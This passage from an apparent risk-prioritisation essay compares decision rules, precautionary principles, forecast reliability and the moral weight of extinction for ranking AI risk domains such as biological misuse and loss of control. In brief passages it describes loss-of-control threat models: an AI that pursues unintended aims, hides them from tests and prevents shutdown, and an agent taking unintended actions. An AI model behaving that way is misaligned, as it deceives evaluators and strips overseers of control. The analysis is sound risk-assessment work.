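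Insurance is a weak example, since insurers set their prices from very good records of how often people die. Clarke makes a better argument in his 2008 paper *Possibilistic thinking*. He argues that large disasters are too rare to provide the meaningful distribution of events that some methods need. He offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilities and wants planners to keep considering likelihood.

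His book, finished before Hurricane Katrina, included a scenario in which New Orleans flooded. He says the engineering knowledge to keep the water out already existed, and researchers had a good idea of how many residents wouldn't evacuate, yet officials behaved as if nobody could have prepared. Katrina and the missing coronavirus scenario in Britain are both good evidence for writing down the worst case. But a planner can't work out from them how much to spend on preparing for a flood compared with a fire.

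Another sociologist, Frank Furedi, thinks this kind of reasoning bases policy on imagination. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi (2009) argues that asking what could possibly go wrong always invites the answer "everything", and that people then treat what could happen as what probably will. A lack of evidence no longer counts against a threat and may even make it seem worse. One of his examples is the American case for invading Iraq. The "one percent doctrine", under which officials were to treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, fits the same pattern.

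Furedi's other main example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. The British and American governments described the problem in dramatic terms, and one leading computer scientist placed its full impact among the "unknown unknowns". Few serious failures followed, but companies and governments had spent years repairing their software, so the outcome doesn't show that the fear was baseless.

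Furedi is right that possibilities have no natural stopping point. Experiments on probability neglect, in which people react to a frightening outcome with little regard for its odds, give his worry some support. But he treats possibilistic thinking as a replacement for probability, and Clarke doesn't go that far. Furedi's preference for calculating risks doesn't help when there is nothing to calculate from, though Clarke's approach does lack a way to rule scenarios out.

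### Sorting scenarios by what is known

Starting with *What's the worst case* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz sorts scenarios into three groups. Some are shown to be possible, meaning they are consistent with everything we know. Others are shown to be impossible because they contradict something we know. The rest are undecided. A scenario in the first group may still be extremely unlikely.

*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes several ways to get the sorting wrong, such as treating undecided scenarios as impossible. The UN's climate panel did this in 2001 when it took its range for future sea level rise entirely from climate models that left out the melting of polar ice sheets, so it understated the uncertainty.

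A second mistake is to call a disaster impossible because scientists have ruled out every proposed way it could happen. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, a safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed the collider to create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz presumes the collider is safe, but points out that the argument doesn't rule out a theory nobody has thought of.

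Betz also warns against the guru fallacy, his term for using experts' probabilities without evidence that the experts know anything about the particular question. An evaluator who accepted the AI panel's 17% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI without checking for such evidence would risk committing this fallacy.

Here is how scenarios from two AI domains might be sorted:

| | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
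|---|---|---|
| Shown possible | A contagious disease kills tens of millions of people, as influenza did from 1918 | An AI agent takes consequential actions its operators didn't intend, as happened in summer 2026 |
| Undecided | AI enables an unskilled attacker to cause a pandemic that deadly | An AI system permanently escapes human control and kills most of humanity |
| Shown impossible | A toxin multiplies and spreads from person to person like a virus | One of the largest current models runs in full on a single stolen phone |

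The sorting removes some bad scenarios, but it doesn't rank the two domains. If evaluators count only scenarios shown to be possible, neither domain has an AI-caused catastrophe, because AI's part in the pandemic is still undecided. If they also count undecided scenarios, both domains have one. A note in Betz's chapter *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the general point that which scenarios people count as possible can matter as much as which decision rule they then use.

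The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) makes two suggestions that help a little. The first is to state who has the burden of proof, those who say a scenario is possible or those who say it isn't. The second is to grade worst cases by how many disputed assumptions they need. A "plausible" worst case has at most one assumption that is borderline impossible. A "possible" one has several, but survives attempts to refute it. A "conceivable" one sets everything to its worst value and does not survive them, so Curry considers it of academic interest only.

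On this scale the pandemic might count as plausible, since its main disputed assumption is that AI can get an unskilled person through the laboratory work. Loss of control requires a system that pursues unintended aims for a long time, hides them from tests and prevents people from shutting it down, so it might count only as possible. But an analyst could as easily split the laboratory work into four assumptions, which would reverse the order. Curry also warns that counting assumptions can mislead, because some hardly affect the outcome and others interact.

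The number of assumptions is too easy to manipulate to decide a scenario's rank. Listing them is more useful because it shows which test could move a scenario out of the undecided group. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was such a test, and repeating it with current models would provide more evidence about biological misuse than further argument over definitions.

### Three decision rules on one table

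Suppose an evaluator has sorted the scenarios and must divide a year of testing between biological misuse and fraud. Suppose also that fraud does 30 units of harm, and a full year of fraud testing would prevent all of it. AI may or may not enable a pandemic. If it does, the pandemic does 100 units of harm, and a full year of biological testing would prevent 70 of them. Splitting the year would achieve 60% of each reduction, because the first tests in each domain are the most useful.

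| Testing plan | Harm if the pandemic threat is real | Harm if it is not | Largest regret | Highest expected harm, for a 1–10% chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on biology | 60 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| All on fraud | 100 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Split | 70 | 12 | 12 | 17.8 |

**Maximin** chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 60, 100 and 70, so maximin puts all the effort into biology. It uses no probabilities and only requires the evaluator to rank outcomes by severity.

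**Minimax regret** means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more harm a plan leaves than the best plan for the same situation. If the threat is real, putting everything into fraud leaves 100 units of harm and the best plan leaves 60, so the regret is 40. If the threat isn't real, putting everything into biology has a regret of 30. The split's regret is never more than 12, so it is the plan to choose under this rule. The rule doesn't require probabilities either, but it does require amounts of harm that can be subtracted.

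**Maxmin expected utility** compares plans by their expected harm at the least favourable probability in a range, and selects the plan with the lowest. Here that probability is 10%, because harm is greater under every plan if the threat is real. Putting everything into fraud is the plan selected, with an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

All three rules are cautious in some sense, but they lead to three different plans. With maxmin expected utility, the choice depends on the top of the probability range. The choice is fraud if the top is below about 29%, the split from there to about 64%, and biology above that. An evaluator who can't rule out any probability, even 100%, gets the same answer as with maximin. Evaluators who use this rule still have to argue about probabilities, but only about the top of the range.

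Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, because adding an option that is not chosen can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an outside laboratory offers to remove all the pandemic harm at a cost equal to 8 units of harm. This would leave 38 units whether or not the threat is real, because nobody would be testing for fraud. The best possible result if the threat is real is now 38 instead of 60. The largest regrets become 30 for biology, 62 for fraud, 32 for the split and 38 for the laboratory. The rule now chooses biology over the split, although the harm under those two plans has not changed.

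Philosophers disagree about which rule is truly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by being cautious. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome.

One reason to be this cautious is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Another is risk avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates the two and argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for a precautionary principle. The difference affects how a ranking should respond to evidence. A reliable estimate of 1 in 50,000 should be able to change the minds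 of evaluators who put pandemics first only because they don't know the odds, but it might not change the minds of those who do so because they give large disasters extra weight.

### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's objection

A precautionary principle calls for action against a serious threat before scientists have proved that the threat is real. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a weak version, in which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States produced a stronger one. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

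Using maximin as the principle in every case would be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that maximin should apply only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

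1. Decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner thinks this restricted rule matches people's judgements in clear cases, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that several precautionary practices taken from navigation fit those judgements better than any single principle does.

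The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more damaging objection. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids opposite courses of action at once, because regulation creates risks too. In AI, the principle would forbid both releasing and withholding a model that finds software flaws, since releasing it could let criminals attack hospitals and withholding it could leave hospitals with flaws that their own staff would have found and fixed.

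One reply is that this only defeats a principle with no limits. Hansson treats "this might lead to disaster" as a preliminary argument, which loses its force if the alternative might lead to an equal disaster. The evaluator then has to compare the two in more detail. The philosopher David Resnik asks only for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost and proportion. Gardiner's conditions also remove many conflicts, because a course of action fails them if it doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. Sunstein himself accepts maximin under some conditions, which Betz describes as weaker than Gardiner's.

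These replies keep the principle from contradicting itself, but they make it less decisive. Whoever applies it must judge what is realistic and proportionate, which is hard without some idea of likelihood.

### Do the conditions hold for testing effort?

Gardiner's conditions suit decisions such as whether to ban a technology, where a mistake could deprive people of its benefits for years. A mistake about where to test does much less harm, because it uses up some months of expert time and still produces information.

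The first condition holds for loss of control and for AI-enabled pandemics, but not for fraud, where decades of records give at least a rough baseline. A ranking of all three therefore mixes domains that meet the condition with one that doesn't.

The second condition is doubtful. The gains that maximin gives up here are reductions in everyday harm that testing could have achieved elsewhere, and these matter to people who lose their savings to fraud. The condition comes closer to holding if every domain already gets a basic level of testing and the ranking only decides where the extra effort goes.

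The third condition, that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum as an insurance policy does, causes the most trouble. Testing a model for biological misuse doesn't guarantee that minimum, because evaluators may miss a capability or another company may release a similar model. Loss of control could also still cause human extinction, however thorough the biological testing. If every testing plan leaves extinction possible, all the plans have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. Maximin gave an answer for the invented table only because biological testing reliably shrank the worst case in that table.

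Maximin compares the options an evaluator can choose, but ranking risk domains by worst-case severity ignores what testing could change. Maximin therefore supports that ranking less than it first appears to.

The fourth condition depends on the plausibility bar, and both domains could meet a bar as low as Britain's.

The full maximin argument mostly fails for testing. A weaker principle, like the one in the Rio Declaration, works much better because a decision that takes so few resources doesn't need such a strong justification. Missing probabilities are no reason to leave a domain untested when a modest test could reveal a serious danger. This justifies giving the domain some effort, but it doesn't show that the domain should come first.

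### Are extinction probabilities worth using?

The sharpest dispute over AI probabilities concerns human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would rest on very few cases. It would also describe current systems, not the future ones that worry people.

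The second way is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have seen. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few changed their minds, even though the tournament offered them money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that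 go beyond AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, and around a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore go a lifetime without being detected. They also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

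The tournament organisers have since scored the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The superforecasters gave the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

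Narayanan and Kapoor had advised that if people trust any of these figures, they should trust the superforecasters'. The scoring does little to support that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI. But it doesn't support the experts' 3% either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, and someone can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply predicting no change.

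### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates of extinction risk and help even if that risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, as when a hospital can keep working without its computers.

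This is good advice for cyberattacks and pandemics, because the same defences work against many versions of each threat and nobody has to agree on a probability first. It is less helpful for loss of control, where people could not recover from the feared outcome. It also doesn't remove the need to rank, because a government that can fund hospital backups or disease surveillance, but not both, still has to choose.

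Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenario planning. A reader's comment under the essay makes another good point, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. Their *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. But a median is a claim about probability, and a reader worried about catastrophe mainly wants to know about outcomes far from the median.

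Refusing to estimate a risk's probability can hide a judgement about it. An evaluator who ignores extinction because estimates of its probability are unreliable makes the same choice as one who puts that probability near zero.

A break-even calculation makes the judgement explicit. A 3% chance that AI kills 8 billion people, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 3 million expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 390,000. Both are far above the 12,000 added deaths a year in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, so extinction from AI ranks higher whichever median is used. It would rank below bioterrorism only if its probability by 2100 were less than about 1 in 8,500, roughly a thirtieth of the superforecasters' median.

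Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true probability may well be that low, and no track record could prove them wrong. Even so, people who can't agree on the probability may agree on whether it is above 1 in 8,500, because that is an easier question.

Their strongest argument is about legitimacy, that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a number it cannot explain to them. This applies much less to testing, because choosing which tests to run limits almost nobody's freedom. They also say that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

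### When to leave probability out

An evaluator can reasonably leave probability out when comparing two scenarios if the evidence doesn't show which is more likely. Extinction from loss of control and extinction from an engineered pandemic may be such a pair for someone who distrusts every published forecast. That evaluator loses little information by treating the two as equal, or by ranking first the one that testing could do more to address.

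It is also reasonable when the decision is small and the result will teach something. For example, a week of exploratory tests in an unexamined domain needs no probability to justify it. Such testing should have an end date, because Furedi's complaint about imagination becoming policy applies to a programme that continues for years without finding anything and without anyone asking why.

Leaving probability out is much harder to defend when a speculative domain takes effort away from one with well-documented harm, or when the ranking will be used to justify restricting a technology. Somebody then suffers a known loss, and the mere possibility of harm can't justify that loss, because too many harms are possible. The evaluator should at least publish the break-even probability and say whether the risk is above or below it. In the invented table, moving half the year from fraud to biology reduces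 expected harm only if the chance that the pandemic threat is real exceeds about 29%. An evaluator who can't say whether it does should start with the cheapest biological test that would help them decide.

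## How much more extinction should count than its death toll

A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. By that count, extinction would rank below AI-enabled bioterrorism, for which Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths a year. Many philosophers think a death toll leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, because there would be no later generations. An evaluator who agrees has to decide how much extra weight to give extinction, and that decision can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the probabilities.

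### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is larger than the gap between the 99% war and extinction.

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill only 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to see a larger gap between peace and such a war than between the war and extinction. He thought the second gap was much larger, because the survivors of a war could rebuild and humanity might then survive for a very long time.

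In 2013, Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) sets out his calculation and disputes it. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the future holds 10^16 lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 10^8, or 100 million, lives on average. Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

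Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) makes a similar case about existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent collapse. Ord also argues that extinction would end a project that earlier generations built and handed on. This reason doesn't depend on how many people might live in future, but it doesn't establish how much more extinction should count than its death toll.

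### Writing the weight as a multiplier

An evaluator can score each domain with a formula that separates extinction from other harm:

$$S = D + w \times q \times N$$

Here *D* is the expected deaths a year from events that leave survivors, *q* is the yearly probability of extinction, *N* is the world's population and *w* is the weight on extinction. A weight of 1 counts only the death toll. If extinction also prevents *F* future lives, and each counts as much as a life now, the weight is 1 + *F*/*N*. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the weight is about 1.25 million.

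The table shows scores for three invented domains. Everyday harm kills 20,000 people a year and can't cause extinction. Biological misuse kills 12,000 a year and has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing extinction. Loss of control kills 100 a year and has a 1 in a million yearly chance of doing so.

| Weight | Everyday harm | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 12,800 | 8,100 |
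| 5 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 40,100 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 92,000 | 800,100 |
| 1.25 million | 20,000 | 1 billion | 10 billion |

Loss of control moves from last to first once the weight passes about 2.5. Biological misuse overtakes everyday harm at a weight of 10, and the order stays the same at higher weights. With Bostrom's weight, the 12,000 deaths from smaller biological attacks make up about 0.001% of that domain's score, so tripling them would barely change the score, while doubling the extinction probability would double it. A large weight makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the extinction probabilities, which are its least reliable figures.

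Giving extinction a large extra weight also makes the boundaries between domains more important. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that in common accounts of AI-caused extinction, the direct hazard is an engineered virus or nuclear weapons. If evaluators count a virus designed by a rogue AI system under biological misuse instead of loss of control, its extinction probability also counts there, which could decide which domain ranks first.

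### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They changed Parfit's nuclear war to an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% death toll to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who gave the expected order then chose which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

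The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Each person saw one version of the question, and only the British and American samples included all five versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Students | Existential risk group |
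|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate deaths and neglected the long-term consequences. The result of reminding participants of those consequences supports this, although the reminder's wording may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The sterility result is weaker evidence because the increase among American participants was not statistically significant.

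People who find extinction uniquely bad may still give it only a little extra weight. Their answer implies that extinction is more than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. If they judge the smaller catastrophe by its death toll alone, they give extinction more than 1.6 times (2 × 0.8) the weight its death toll would warrant, but the experiment can't distinguish a multiplier of 2 from one of a million.

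*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's top priority. In one survey of 251 Americans, preventing extinction ranked sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

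A 5% chance of extinction over a century means 4 million expected deaths a year, so these priorities don't follow expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A short course in expected-value reasoning didn't change them. Coleman and colleagues suggest people may care more about relieving present suffering, or may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. People could rank extinction lower for either reason without thinking it a small loss.

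### Do people who never exist count?

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction harms the people it kills but not those it prevents from existing. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, among others, defend a related position called neutrality, on which creating happy people doesn't in itself make the world better. On either view, the weight of extinction relative to its death toll stays close to 1, however long the future might be.

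Parfit's best-known reply is the non-identity problem. Suppose a government policy uses up a resource and makes life much worse a century later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living then would not have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy isn't worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong.

This is a serious problem for a strict person-affecting view. But it doesn't show that a missing generation is a loss, because someone can want later people to have good lives without thinking it matters whether they exist. The American public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

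### Thorstad's objection about later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but disputes how many there will be. *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* in each. The expected value of the future is

$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

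At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future after this century is equal to the value of 4 centuries, while at 0.1% it is equal to 999. Surviving this century secures both its own value and that expected future value, for a total of *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

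If a century of human life is worth about as much as the lives of everyone alive now, and the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century, the weight on extinction is roughly 1/*r*. At a risk of 20%, the weight is 5, far below Bostrom's 1.25 million. People who think extinction is very likely in every century therefore have less reason to give it a large weight.

Thorstad also argues that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is actually enormous. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving a billion years, the risk in each century must be below about 2 in a million. Many longtermists, who give priority to the long-term future, estimate this century's risk at 15–20%, which is roughly 100,000 times higher.

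The correction can change practical decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. In their most favourable model, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. The cost rises to $50–200 if the total extinction risk is 20% per century, and to $250–1,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

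The main reply is that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with high risk now and much lower risk later. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 16 centuries. This implies a weight of about 800. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the weight falls to about 20.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk are weak. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk several hundredfold. New technology has created many of the dangers, and future technology will be more powerful. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period.

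*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on that possibility. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could reach near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. The value of preventing extinction then falls only a hundredfold, which would leave Bostrom's weight at about 12,500. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a constant risk, because even a small chance of a very safe future can dominate the average. But the weight now depends on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check, and the essay later considers futures with 10^52 people or more.

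### Tiny chances of enormous losses

With stakes that large, almost any chance of extinction can outweigh a known harm. At Bostrom's weight, a domain with a one in a trillion yearly chance of causing extinction scores 10,000 deaths a year. With 10^52 future lives, a yearly chance of 1 in 10^40 would score a trillion deaths a year. Every domain with an imaginable route to extinction would then outrank every domain without one. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a version for harms, in which any disaster, however bad, is preferable to a tiny chance of some far larger one.

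Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then one worth 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

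Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three unwelcome results:

- **Recklessness:** giving up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a huge one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk.
- **Non-transitivity:** denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

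Evaluators could avoid recklessness by capping the value of the future or ignoring very small probabilities, but either approach makes them timid. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly because rejecting it can make today's choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. In his example, someone deciding how to help people now might first have to find out how good people's lives were in ancient India.

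That is a real theoretical drawback, but a small one for evaluators, who already use plausibility thresholds to exclude remote scenarios. The fanaticism objection counts against relying on futures with 10^52 people, or on a test that would change the risk by one part in a trillion. It gives evaluators little reason to dismiss loss of control, because the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is not tiny.

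The weight can stay large even when an evaluator doubts the moral theory behind it. An evaluator who gives Bostrom's view only a 1% chance of being right, and averages across moral views, still gets a weight of about 12,500. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this is a general problem with such averaging, because any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes the whole decision reckless.

### Is extinction the worst case?

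Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that risk aversion could count against a high weight on extinction, though an evaluator who is cautious about large disasters might expect it to support one. The reason is that a long future in which most people suffer would be worse than no future.

His model includes a long happy future with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The misery is as bad as the happiness is good. Lowering the chance of extinction raises the probability of both futures by the same small proportion. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely, expected value strongly favours preventing extinction.

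One common risk-averse theory takes the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome and raises it to a power above one. With a power of 2, a 50% chance of 100 units of benefit is worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 units, so 30 units for certain would be better. Preferring the certain 30 units requires a power above about 1.74, and Pettigrew thinks most people would consider that preference reasonable. In his model, any power above about 1.41 makes hastening extinction better than preventing it.

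Pettigrew doesn't endorse that conclusion and notes that many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermist assumptions behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies that even strong risk aversion wouldn't justify hastening extinction, because people could work directly on the dangers that future generations will face. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects to basing the choice on the population's attitudes to risk, since nobody has a suitable principle for combining those attitudes when the choice affects how many people will exist.

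The replies weaken the case for hastening extinction, but they don't show that extinction is the worst possible outcome. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a small oligarchy enslaves most of humanity. That outcome falls under power centralization, so an evaluator who ranks strictly by worst case and counts future lives might have to rank power centralization first.

### The case from people now alive

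Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without counting extinction as far worse than its death toll. They think the longtermist argument demands too much. If losing future generations is an overwhelming loss, governments should cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would never accept.

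They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, for catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. A ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters costs less than $400 billion and lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
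3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US transport department uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme would pay for itself even if only they were counted. The argument's weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't derive from evidence about each measure. The programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Its AI part would cost at most $10 billion, so that part would break even if it lowered the risk over the decade by only about 1 in 65,000.

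Shulman and Thornley would still count future generations to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for large refuges where survivors could later rebuild civilization. Under this approach, public choice sets the weight instead of philosophical argument, and the surveys suggest that the weight would be modest.

### Which domains move

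The next table shows how likely extinction must be for a domain to outrank one that kills 12,000 people a year and can't cause extinction. If each death is valued at $8 million, a 20% rise in cybercrime would do about that much harm.

| Weight | Assumption behind it | Break-even chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only people alive now count | 1 in 670,000 |
| 5 | 20% risk in every century | 1 in 3.3 million |
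| 800 | 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 1 in 530 million |
| 1.25 million | Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 1 in 830 billion |

At a weight of 1, loss of control and cybercrime break even when the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 670,000. The superforecasters' median for AI is higher, at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Raising the weight can therefore change the order of the two only for someone who puts the chance below the break-even point.

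For people who think extinction is likely, even the choice between expected harm and worst case doesn't change which risk ranks first. *The Problem*, an August 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building smarter-than-human AI with current methods would probably cause human extinction. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years, for example, would mean 400 million expected deaths a year, so loss of control would rank first under both rules.

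Biological misuse also rises above fraud and ordinary cybercrime as the weight grows, but whether it ranks above loss of control depends on the probabilities. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. On those figures, AI ranks higher at a weight of 1 unless engineered pandemics that leave survivors kill more than about 5.6 million people a year on average. A larger weight raises that threshold.

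Nuclear weapons fall furthest in the ranking as extinction is given more weight. Ord gives a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. If a full-scale war kills 5 billion people, the expected toll is 2.5 million deaths a year, about the same as from extinction by engineered pandemics. If extinction counts for five times its death toll, nuclear war's score rises only to 2.8 million, while engineered pandemics' score rises to 12 million. Shulman and Thornley likewise expect a strong longtermist policy to move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

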